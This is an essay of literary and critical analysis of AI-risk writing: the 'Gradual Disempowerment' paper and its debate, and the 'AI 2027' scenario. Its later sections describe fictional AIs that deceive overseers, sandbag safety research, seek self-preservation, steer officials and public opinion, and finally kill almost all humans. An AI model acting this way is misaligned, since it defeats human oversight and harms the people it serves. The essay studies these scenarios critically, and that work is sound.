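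"Gradual Disempowerment" compares people to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food, shelter and medicine but can't influence the farm and have no idea what it is for. The image conveys helplessness and incomprehension more quickly than an account of institutional complexity would. But a farm has a farmer, who owns the animals and sends them to slaughter, while nobody causes the loss of control in the paper. The farmer also keeps cattle because they are useful, whereas people in the paper are at risk because nobody needs them any more. Horses after the arrival of the tractor would have been a better comparison, because nobody conquered them and farmers bred fewer once they no longer needed as many.

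### Feedback in the villain's place

The fifth part of the paper, on how the systems affect one another, explains why the remedies readers will think of for such a future might fail.

Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and people ask their government to tax the companies that own it and share out the money. The government then gets its revenue from AI profits, so it needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. Citizens might try to organise, but AI also makes that harder by giving governments more influence over what people think and do. They might appeal instead to a culture that values human work. But the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on changing that culture and lobbying the government, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend on both.

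A villain in a thriller would have to foresee each of these moves to defeat it, but feedback can defeat them without foresight because they all depend on institutions that are losing their need for people. This makes the paper tense, since readers can feel trapped even though nobody is trying to trap them.

Kulveit described the same pattern in conversations about the paper. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), he compared it to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea from one cup to another. When he said that people would lose economic power, listeners replied that the state would redistribute wealth. When he doubted the state, they pointed to culture and democratic institutions, and when he doubted culture, they went back to economics or government. He considered each answer reasonable, but each shift puts more strain on whichever system has to protect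 people in the end. He met this pattern most often among people who specialised in just one of the three areas.

Feedback alone doesn't explain the loss of control, however, because it could equally prevent it. The reviewer asked why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another that way. The co-author who answered him in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that the economy and culture are closely linked, but thought they could just as easily go wrong together. The outcome depends on how strong the competitive pressure is and how strongly people resist it. The reviewer wanted examples, such as a strong incentive to stop producing food, with an estimate of its strength. When he tried to think of concrete cases himself, the pressures didn't seem strong to him.

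### Who is left with power

The reviewer could easily imagine most people losing power. Without wages, they would depend on whoever owned the machines, and governments would have less reason to care about them. He thought power would become concentrated among owners, executives and officials, and doubted that they would lose it unless their AI systems were misaligned. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human.

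He then applied the argument to particular people and found it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. He reasoned that there are few of them and that they would want truthful AI advisers, which would warn them in time to make a deal. At worst, he suggested, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed above ground, then come out and control whatever the delegates had won.

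Naming people changes how the argument reads. The paper's "decision-makers at all levels" can lose their places one after another without readers expecting a fight. But if one of them is Xi, who commands an army, readers will want to know what happened to the army.

In the discussion, Kulveit replied with a different example of a ruler, the British monarch. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. Kings once had a good deal of say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now the money is the king's only in name. This may be the best image in the debate for a gradual loss of control, because the monarch's name stayed in place for centuries while the monarch's power declined, and no single year marks the change.

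Another commenter pointed out that the change had involved a lot of bloodshed. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. After Louis XVI was executed in France, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the rest. Kulveit's example had seemed to show a change that nobody caused only because he began and ended the story with the tax office.

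The same commenter then suggested that control might be lost more quietly, with AI talking people into giving it up. French aristocrats read Voltaire because he was wittier than anyone who flattered them, and some came to believe what he and writers like him said about power. But eighteenth-century France had few witty royalists, whereas a small share of future computing power might produce enough entertaining arguments for keeping humans in control.

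Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control the large states and companies. He thought the person nominally in charge was often closer to a servant of the institution, and he assumed that institutions would align their AI systems with institutional interests. This makes the ministry or company itself an actor, with aims that may not belong to anyone who works there. The reviewer asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

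Steve Byrnes, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, was torn about whether good advice would save people. He based his pessimism on what he called a law of conservation of wisdom, by which an AI that satisfies foolish preferences won't produce wisdom. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief can have an AI that fully respects this wish and still end up miserable or dead. The AI could have warned them, but they had asked not to hear it.

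### When the machines start wanting things

If every human loses control of wealth, something else has to control it. The basic mechanism in "Gradual Disempowerment" requires only that AI be better than people at useful work, but the discussion kept returning to what AI systems might own or want.

A critic of the paper assumed that society wouldn't grant AI systems strong rights, such as property ownership, before it was confident that they were aligned. In the comments under the paper, one of its authors said he expected this assumption to break down first. He added that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

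Another author explained to the reviewer how even powerful people might give up control. He imagined such a person accepting a century of wealth and power, after which "my AI will take over my domain and do as it pleases". This sentence has a character, a bargain and a deadline, much like the plot of *Faust*. It also gives the AI wishes. The author said that his story didn't rely on misalignment and that the real problem was people trading the long term for the short. He worried that they might knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it.

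*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, although sceptical, gives the fullest scenario, in an attempt to give the argument its best chance. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival power blocs and hundreds of smaller firms selling AI products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they have preferences, and companies that indulge those preferences do better. People adopt beliefs that excuse this. If an AI wants to make paperclips, they say, "who am I to judge?" They also come to prefer advisers that flatter them, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own purposes.

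His scenario has dialogue, vanity and bad faith, which the paper lacks. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale unlikely. He ruled out any plot to seize power, yet he made the loss of control complete by giving the machines goals.

Zvi Mowshowitz does something similar when he summarises the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He writes that people voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, "after which AIs control the future" and a growing share of its resources. The subject changes from people to AIs partway through the sentence, so AIs end up in charge even though Mowshowitz never describes them seizing power.

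### From lost influence to extinction

The step from powerlessness to death is the hardest to picture. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for it in one sentence of their summary: the loss would be global and permanent, and human flourishing takes substantial resources. That sentence leaves out who would use those resources instead, and why nobody would set some aside for humans. Critch's last paragraph about farmland and oxygen had the same gap.

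The reviewer thought it would be very cheap to keep all existing people alive, and suggested a limit of eight babies per person, with stricter limits later. Somebody defending the paper agreed that oligarchs or states could easily afford this, but expected them to prefer something else, such as running a simulation of humanity's greatest achievements and best days, or forcing everyone to upload their minds to save money. These endings are easy to picture, but in each of them somebody decides that existing people cost too much, so they no longer describe a process that nobody causes.

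The same discussion produced a better reason for concern. Even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, perhaps because they needed them. If that need disappeared, a bad government could do far more harm. This makes extinction easier to believe without describing how it would happen. One participant said that a listener had called the argument "indefinite pessimism", because it gives a reason to expect trouble without specifying what form the trouble would take. Another compared it to playing a chess master, where you can predict that you will lose but not how, though the comparison is imperfect because a chess master is trying to win.

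In a comment under the paper, a critic asked for what he called a simple caricature scenario, with each step plausible, in which AI systems colonise the stars while the last humans slowly starve. He couldn't fill the gaps in such a scenario himself. He wondered, for instance, what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He wanted one example to show that the outcome could happen, though he didn't claim it was impossible.

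### Readers who look away

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit wrote that people willing to discuss other AI dangers tended to avoid this one, which he called a flinch. A researcher might agree about jobs but, when the conversation reached culture or the state, change the subject to whether machines would really outcompete people at giving massages. Others mistook the argument for a story they already knew, such as Christiano's influence-seeking patterns. Alignment researchers often said that aligned AI would solve the problem later, or that everyone was doomed anyway.

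Kulveit suspected that incentives were partly responsible. AI companies had built their plans around technical dangers, and careers and grants in AI safety had a similar focus. One reader who worked on technical alignment admitted that he felt an impulse to dismiss the problem because he had plenty of ideas about alignment and none about this. But Kulveit wrote in his conclusion that he didn't really know what was going on.

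The paper's form is another possible explanation. Readers tend to remember a story by its people and events, and they can easily replace an argument that has neither with the most similar story they know. In the comments under *Shell Games and Flinches*, some readers thought a simpler explanation was enough. One had read the executive summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped. Another said that the paper had taken him 20 to 30 minutes and wasn't easy, although he knew the authors. The word "gradual" may also have misled readers, since one commenter thought most people would take it to mean decades, when the process might take months or a few years.

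"Gradual Disempowerment" frightened at least one reader, a senior employee at a large technology company, who sent a link to an acquaintance. The acquaintance described the tone of the message as "holy smokes, we are totally screwed". The paper evidently had this effect without using characters, though one message is little evidence of how readers in general react.

Kulveit had found a similar fault in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thought it was detailed about curing diseases but extremely vague about how people would fare once the economy no longer needed them. One commenter had much the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment*, calling its examples small and local. He wanted "an ambitious (if incomplete) and partly arbitrary picture" of how the whole process might go. The commenter preferred TASRA, a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer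 scientist Stuart Russell that illustrates its types of risk with short stories.

Anyone who tells this as a story has to accept that it will be "partly arbitrary". Another commenter offered a concrete story, gave anything like it a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and said that it sounded closer to science fiction. When someone asked how people could lose everything even if alignment were solved, the answer described a universe full of worker AIs and about five people who are permanently high. One further person has had himself copied repeatedly and has replaced almost everything he once cared about with an obsession with growth. He is a vivid and rather sad character who wanted power for some purpose and lost the purpose while competing for it, but he still ends up with the universe.

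Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) shortened the paper for the July 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and made its title a complete sentence, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Humanity is the subject, but "faces" describes no action on its part. The original abstract had AI systems pursuing bad outcomes "more aggressively" than people had. In the new one, they "amplify existing misalignments", which makes them sound less like attackers.

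Other people turned the argument into scenes. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary*, from an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, begins with "You find yourself in 2040." You have plenty of money, entertainment made to your taste and a charming AI companion. Then you realise that you have no job and no power to do anything, and can barely form connections with other people because they are busy talking to their chatbots. Within two paragraphs, the summary supplies the date, the character and the moment of recognition that the paper lacks. It also mentions a takeover, but only to say that the Terminator has not carried one out. The scene starts after the loss is complete, however. Showing how it happened would take a character who had lived through the earlier years, which some later stories have.

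## AI 2027: decisions pass from people to AI month by month

*AI 2027* covers the years that BlueDot's scene set in 2040 leaves out, and is organized by date rather than around a single character. The entries from "Mid 2025" to "Late 2026" cover several months each. Every month of 2027 has its own entry, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and more happens each month. In the ending where the fictional company OpenBrain keeps racing, the later entries cover a whole year each.

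AI 2027 is written almost entirely in the present tense, as if nobody yet knew what came next. OpenBrain numbers its models from Agent-0 to Agent-5, so readers who can't follow the technical detail can still see that it is using a weaker model, Agent-3, to check Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, which diverge in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

*AI 2027* accompanies its story with figures, and the paginated edition has a small chart in the margin of each chapter that gives a sense of the state of the world. The figures for 2026 are all about money and electricity, such as OpenBrain's revenue ($35 billion) and the share of US power capacity that AI takes up (2.5 per cent), so readers have to work out from the story how much people still decide.

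### Who hands over what

AI 2027 usually makes clear what its automated systems are doing and why people let them do it. Ngo couldn't tell what the systems in Christiano's 2019 post were doing.

| | Who decides to hand over | What they gain | What they can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, January to September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | A year of progress in training methods every month, and later every week | Follow the work they supervise |
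| Government, from December 2027 | Senior officials with access to Agent-5 | A better adviser than any employee they have had | Judge the advice for themselves, or comfortably do without it |
| Armed forces, 2028 | American commanders, and their Chinese counterparts | Weapons to match the other side's | Keep people in the loop |
| Daily life, 2028 and 2029 | Almost everyone | Generous incomes, cures and entertainment | Resist, if the AIs turned on them |

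The last three rows come from the ending in which OpenBrain races on.

AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's researchers losing their role over nine months. In January, each of them becomes the manager of a team of AIs. By March, Agent-3 does all the coding, and OpenBrain keeps its engineers because they are good at managing copies of Agent-3. In April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so Agent-2 helps them. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, though some haven't noticed and get in the way by micromanaging. The best researchers still have ideas, but the AIs immediately answer many of them with a report explaining that they tested the idea three weeks ago and it looked unpromising.

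A researcher who gets such a report learns from a prompt and thorough answer that her thinking is three weeks out of date, though nobody has overruled or dismissed her.

*AI 2027* also estimates that in June, removing all of OpenBrain's people would slow its research by 50 per cent. By then, progress in training methods is ten times as fast as it would be without AI, so removing the AIs would slow it by 90 per cent. By the same calculation, removing AI would have slowed progress by a third in early 2026, when AI made it 1.5 times as fast, and by two-thirds in January 2027, when AI made it three times as fast. In September, when progress is 50 times as fast, removing AI would slow it by 98 per cent. These figures come closer to measuring control than Critch's carpenters did, because a company that would lose 98 per cent of its speed can hardly threaten to switch its AI off.

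In September, people can "barely follow along", and their relationship to the AIs is roughly that of OpenBrain's board of directors to the company. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it gets most of its information about the company from that executive.

The staff also begin to say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning the collective of 300,000 copies rather than any one of them. Halliday had to count clauses to find out who acts in *The Inheritors*, but here the characters themselves make the AI the subject of their sentences, and readers know in which month they do it.

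### Officials who keep the final word

In *AI 2027*, a staffer drafts a memo in February 2027 that sets out the President's options, from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. In February 2028, in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, an AI called Safer-3 sets out his options, and he consults his advisers and picks one. He makes the final decision both times, but by 2028 an AI decides which options he is given. According to a footnote, Safer-3's copies also keep finished reports ready on the hundred questions they expect people to ask. The President isn't especially independent in 2027 either, because he defers to technology executives, who tell him that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs.

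In mid-2027, people at OpenBrain are wary of letting Agent-3 guide the company's strategy, but they become less wary as it builds a strong record on small, short-term decisions. That record is a poor guide to its advice on long-term decisions because, as Christiano argued when he wrote about Bob's vote, nobody can find out soon enough how those decisions turn out.

In the racing ending, senior officials have access to Agent-5 by December 2027, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months, the thought of losing it feels like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but *AI 2027* says the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations" in practice. Because officials still turn down a recommendation now and then, they can go on believing that they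 are in charge.

Christiano's military leaders discover that they have lost control when someone or something ignores their order. The officials in AI 2027 have little chance of making the same discovery, because they hardly ever give an order that Agent-5 hasn't recommended. The law still gives them all the powers they had before.

Commanders hand decisions to AI because they fear falling behind, a reason Critch would recognise. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, the Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States, and each side removes people from decisions to keep up. To the rest of the world, the buildup "seems to have a momentum of its own". Critch would have meant this literally, but in *AI 2027* the impression is mistaken, because the AIs on both sides have been arguing for the weapons.

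The slowdown ending comes closest to a scene at a summit in June 2028, where some of the American delegates wear earpieces to hear advice from Safer-4 and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their own model. The people observe the formalities while the AIs steer the negotiations. The earpiece is a small, familiar object that helps readers picture a diplomat speaking words an AI may have supplied. The American diplomats' two lines of dialogue are both questions about whether the Chinese AI has sabotaged its own safety tests, and readers never learn whether the diplomats thought of these questions themselves.

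The same problem arises inside OpenBrain's laboratory in the slowdown ending. When OpenBrain has to decide whether Safer-4 is safe, the AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some of the safety team beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because its Chinese rival is close behind.

### A public that changes its mind

In July 2027, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 per cent approve, and by October a fifth name AI as the country's most important problem. In the race ending, Americans are losing their jobs by the middle of 2028, but AIs in government manage the change so well that "people are happy to be replaced".

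The public's change of mind is the least convincing step in the sequence. The researchers are displaced over nine monthly entries, but the public's shift takes up a single clause, with no poll and no example of someone who lost a job and didn't mind. Money would explain some of it. But people who had feared for their jobs would presumably argue about it for some time first, and the entry gives only the result.

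Nearly the same sentences appear in the slowdown ending, in October 2028, with Safer-4 in place of Agent-5. Critch reprinted a paragraph to show that changing the roles made no difference to the outcome. In AI 2027 the outcomes are very different, since AI goes on to kill almost everyone in one ending and people flourish in the other. The repetition may only have saved some writing, but it means that a citizen couldn't tell the two futures apart by what she sees. In both, her job has gone, the payments are generous, and new medicines arrive every week.

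By 2029 in the racing ending, people grow more trusting with each week that passes without "dramatic AI treachery". Describing repeated events in a single statement usually hides gradual change, but here the repetition causes it, since each quiet week makes people a little less careful. Leaders and managers carry on with their jobs, but *AI 2027* calls this a charade. Anyone still unhappy can post angry messages that nobody heeds, but most people choose the entertainment instead.

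People also lose influence in the more hopeful ending. In its entry for 2029, *AI 2027* says almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and compares this to a poor country living off giant oil fields. Kulveit and colleagues gave this kind of revenue as a reason for a government to stop listening to its citizens. People in the scenario wonder whether to hold a public debate about where they are heading, and some suggest asking the AI. Others object that it could talk them into anything. The reply is that there's no point in having a superintelligence and not consulting it on the most important questions.

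### Losses without a date

The smallest handover in *AI 2027* appears in a footnote to the mid-2025 entry, and most readers can imagine making it themselves. At first, people want to approve whatever an AI assistant buys for them. "Over the next few years", as the assistants become more reliable, it becomes normal to let them make small purchases alone. Kulveit and colleagues used a consumer buying coffee to show how ordinary people steer an economy, and letting an assistant choose the coffee is one way she might stop steering it. She wouldn't stop in any particular month, so the change doesn't fit the scenario's month-by-month timeline.

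The month-by-month format also gives more space to people who take part in events that can be dated. The slowdown ending describes some two billion people losing influence in one sentence, in which the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" and recognise that they are becoming irrelevant. These regions have no summit or vote of their own in the story.

AI 2027 identifies December 2027 as, "in retrospect", probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The phrase departs from the scenario's present tense because nobody living through that December could have known this. The entry describes a cheerful holiday season, with a booming economy and wonderful new apps on every phone. It adds that people could probably still have shut down Agent-5 if they had tried. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would overpower them if they did. Shutdown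 must have become impossible at some time in between, but no one attempts it, so readers can't tell when.

AI 2027 also dates its events in human time. In September 2027, a year passes every week for the copies of Agent-4, and the first half of 2028 lasts a century for Agent-5. The entry for 2028 covers that century in one sentence. The people in the story have only six months, and they spend much of that time deciding whether to accept advice that took the AI years of thought.

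The monthly entries in AI 2027 look more precise than they are. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so the year's events might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was still the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

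### Marking the predictions

Dates also let people check a scenario against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimated that progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 per cent, but they had expected 85.

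The overall figure is averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. If every prediction had counted equally, the average would have been 75 per cent and the median 84.

In the story, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Christiano wrote only "eventually", so his scenario can't fall behind schedule in this way.

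The AI Futures Project also went through the scenario's prose almost line by line. In one passage, AI assistants order food and ask their users to confirm purchases. The project judged this passage correct and cited an animation in which ChatGPT's agent books a trip. The animation is mainly evidence of what the software can do, rather than of who approves the result.

One reader of the grading observed that AI Futures Project could rigorously check revenue and test scores, but that nobody can check a claim such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Claims about control are nearly as hard to check. If officials in 2028 accepted 95 per cent of an AI's recommendations, they might have lost control of the government, or they might be getting excellent advice. The 5 per cent they rejected would be more informative, because an investigator could find out whether the officials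 got their way.

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, is the measure closest to a handover, but it is hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project found uplift behind schedule, mainly because its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. After that estimate was made, a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nevertheless gave uplift the most weight in their forecasts, though they acknowledged that the length of coding task an AI can manage is easier to measure.

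The AI Futures Project also cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo inferred that AI research as a whole sped up much less, because a shortage of computing power also holds it back. The scenario's 50 per cent for June 2027 differs from the survey's estimate of AI's help because it describes how much the research would lose without the staff.

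## AI 2027: the scheming AI, the vote and the two endings

Most of the handovers to AI in *AI 2027* would fit a story without an antagonist. Researchers fall behind, officials come to rely on good advice, and commanders fear being slower than their rivals. But from September 2027 the scenario also has an antagonist, Agent-4, an AI whose goals conflict with those of the company that built it.

### How Agent-4 comes to want things

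AI 2027 prepares for this change by putting words for an AI's motivation in quotation marks. In the entry for late 2025, an AI has "reflexes" rather than "goals" early in its training, and "drives" later. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company, but the team doesn't know whether it would "want" to. The quotation marks mostly disappear in September. After a brief apology for anthropomorphizing, AI 2027 states that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks" and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

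Agent-3 was also misaligned, but it wasn't plotting. It tried to do what looked good to OpenBrain, which is the failure Christiano described in Part I of his 2019 post. Agent-4 is one of the influence-seekers he described in Part II. *AI 2027* thus moves from Christiano's first failure to his second between two versions of a product, and nobody at OpenBrain decides to make that change. The company trains Agent-4 harder than Agent-3, mostly on difficult tasks, and the training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only appear honest.

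Agent-4 is also less of an individual than its name suggests. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, a single copy doesn't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand, for much the same reasons as companies and bureaucracies do. This is close to the antagonist that Christiano mentioned but never developed, a system that seeks influence although no part of it does. In the same footnote, *AI 2027* follows the staff in calling the whole collective "Agent-4", because it has far fewer internal factions than a human organization. Treating the 300,000 copies as one agent with one plan also solves a plot problem, since the story no longer has to address Ngo's question of how many separate systems could turn against people at the same time.

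Agent-4 deceives its overseers while it works on a successor that will be loyal to it. OpenBrain's staff have only indirect evidence of this. Agent-4 does some safety research better when its workings are slightly disturbed, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes produce false alarms too, and each finding on its own could have an innocent explanation.

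The narrator has already told readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, so they don't share the staff's uncertainty. When OpenBrain later makes some quick repairs and the warning signs go away, the narrator adds that "the problem was real and the fixes didn't work." The narrator has to tell readers what the characters don't know, whereas Golding could leave his readers to recognise the bow for themselves.

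This makes the story tense, but it also makes its characters look more foolish than they are. A reader who had seen only the safety team's memo might well have wanted to keep using Agent-4. Christiano's 2021 story is fairer to its characters because readers understand no more than the investigators do.

### A vote of six to four

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside OpenBrain. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

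A heading then offers readers a choice of two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result.

Christiano doubted that there would be any such moment, and Critch wrote the Production Web to show that replacing the participants makes no difference. In *AI 2027*, replacing two committee members could save humanity. The vote gives readers a decision to argue about and ten people to hold responsible, and the second ending shows what would have happened otherwise, a comparison that none of the gradual accounts offers.

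The committee members are hardly characters, though. Readers don't learn their names, how each of them voted, or what anyone said before the count. In the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* attributes the result to immense public pressure and the members' own fears, but both endings share the story up to that point, including the public's anger, so this doesn't explain why the vote went one way rather than the other.

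By the time the committee votes in October, the company depends on Agent-4 for its daily operations and cybersecurity, and the race makes any pause look like surrender. Much of what Critch would call the process has already happened, and it has made pausing much harder to choose. The vote obscures this by making it seem that people had full control until then and gave it up.

People still have a chance to change course after the vote. In November, in the racing ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods. The vote gets a tally and a heading, but this exchange is more of a scene, with a line of dialogue and a gesture. It might be just as good a turning point, but readers can't choose a version in which the President disagrees.

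The writers finished the racing ending first. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder to write. One of them later discussed the objection that a system as capable as Agent-4 would have prevented the committee from acting against it. The writer called this a good objection and had considered it before, but kept the story as it was. The writer suggested that Agent-4 was perhaps much better at AI research than at corporate politics, and that if it wasn't, readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

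### The racing ending

Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 pursues this goal mostly through office politics and lobbying. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and suggests that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, the loss of control requires much less cunning than Agent-5 has, because the main causes would be competition with China and the officials' dependence on good advice.

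By 2029, the American and Chinese AIs have settled their differences by creating a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe enforces a peace treaty. Poverty has ended, medicine can cure most diseases, and the Dow Jones has passed one million. People mock AI safety researchers because none of the disasters they predicted has happened. Humans have already lost all meaningful political control, but to most of them the alignment problem appears solved.

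In early 2030, the robot economy runs out of room, and Consensus-1 asks to build in the areas where people live. It gets permission without much trouble. Granting it is the last decision that human authorities make in the story, and the request resembles all the recommendations they accepted before. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months. The scenario then describes, in two sentences, how it finds them too much of an impediment and kills almost everyone.

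People have already lost all control before the killing, but the killing settles whether the result is bad. Without it, plenty of readers might accept the life on offer in 2029, just as Clarke could read Part I of Christiano's post as describing a world better than the present one. The killing also supplies what Critch's last paragraph lacks, an identifiable AI that wants the land and removes the people using it.

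AI 2027 calls the killing a "betrayal", and a reader who thinks of it that way will conclude that the trouble with 2029 was a dishonest AI, and that the same idle, well-fed population would have nothing to worry about with an honest one. Readers may then see the contented years as a period of waiting rather than a loss in their own right.

The killing also depends on how little Agent-4 cares about humans. *AI 2027* describes it as caring about them roughly as much as most humans care about insects, but adds in a footnote that it is "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care to some extent. A slightly kinder Agent-4 might have led to a Consensus-1 that left people some land and kept them supplied. People could then have gone on living as they did in 2029 indefinitely, with no more influence than before.

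After everyone is dead, the story describes human-like creatures that the AIs have bred, related to humans as corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. They are a cruel exaggeration of the dependence of the officials of 2028, who almost always accepted Agent-5's recommendations. They show what happened to human judgment better than the killing does, but they appear so late that readers may take them only as a final insult.

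### Who holds power in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and shuts it down after they catch it lying. OpenBrain then builds more transparent AIs, including Safer-2, which turns out to be aligned. The AIs now do what the people in charge of them want, so the remaining issue is who is in charge.

The committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President. It controls half of the world's computing power for AI, because the government has shut down the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sold OpenBrain most of their computers. A few of the people involved fantasize about taking over the world. Some of the others aren't that ruthless, and some are ruthless enough but fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. To discourage plots, the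 committee lets all members read one another's conversations with the AIs.

*AI 2027* treats this concentration of power as a danger. In a box headed "So who rules the future?", it says that the Oversight Committee will eventually have to give up its power or use it to subvert democracy, and it considers both plausible. A footnote compares the two endings using the word "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means people who can shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are the AIs in the racing ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

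The writers pay less attention to what happens to ordinary people's judgment. Several events look different to the public than they do to readers.

| Date | What the public sees | What the reader also learns |
|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI for general use | It has secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI |
| July 2028 | The United States and China agree on a peace treaty | The treaty is a decoy for a second one between the two countries' AIs, which gives the misaligned Chinese AI a share of space |
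| September 2028 | The Vice President assures voters that experts oversee the AIs | He gives no details about the committee |
| About 2030 | Protests bring democracy to China | AIs on both sides had planned the revolution for years |

Public opinion changes quickly after the first of these events. In March 2028, most people want AI development to stop, and the Vice President is trailing badly in the polls. By September he is five points ahead. AI 2027 gives sensible reasons for the shift, including the treaty and the administration's greater openness. But since May, people have been using an AI with orders to make them feel better about AI. The story never returns to those orders, so readers can't tell how much of the shift came from the AI. Both parties get equal help from the AIs in the campaign, which keeps the contest between them fair but doesn't protect voters from the influence of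 the AI that both parties use.

The White House knows about the real treaty, so some people do make an informed choice, but they also give up the ability to change the treaty later. Consensus-1, which the two AIs design in this ending too, must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Unlike a constitution, the agreement can't be amended by ordinary means, either by Congress or by the committee. AI 2027 presents this as a way to make a promise credible between two countries that don't trust each other. It does that, but it also prevents future people from changing course on a very large subject.

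By 2029, almost everyone has an AI adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", which AI 2027 never specifies. The scenario says in a footnote that permanently denying people access to honest superintelligent AI would count as subverting democracy, but it doesn't discuss how close the adviser comes to that.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either ending. It says that it doesn't endorse many of the choices in them, and that the hopeful one relies on luck and on optimistic assumptions about alignment. It promises policy recommendations in a later publication. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", under an agreement between the major powers. The plan's remedy is a slow transition, which is also the kind of transition in which most people would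 expect a gradual loss of control.

### Vividness and argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario persuades readers through narrative technique rather than forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the techniques. One is a shift from neutral to emotional and anthropomorphic language, as the disappearing quotation marks show. Another is changing the subject at awkward moments. In May 2027, for example, readers hear about Agent-3 through a White House briefing where the President and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. Their agreement makes the claim feel established without providing evidence that anyone could build such a system.

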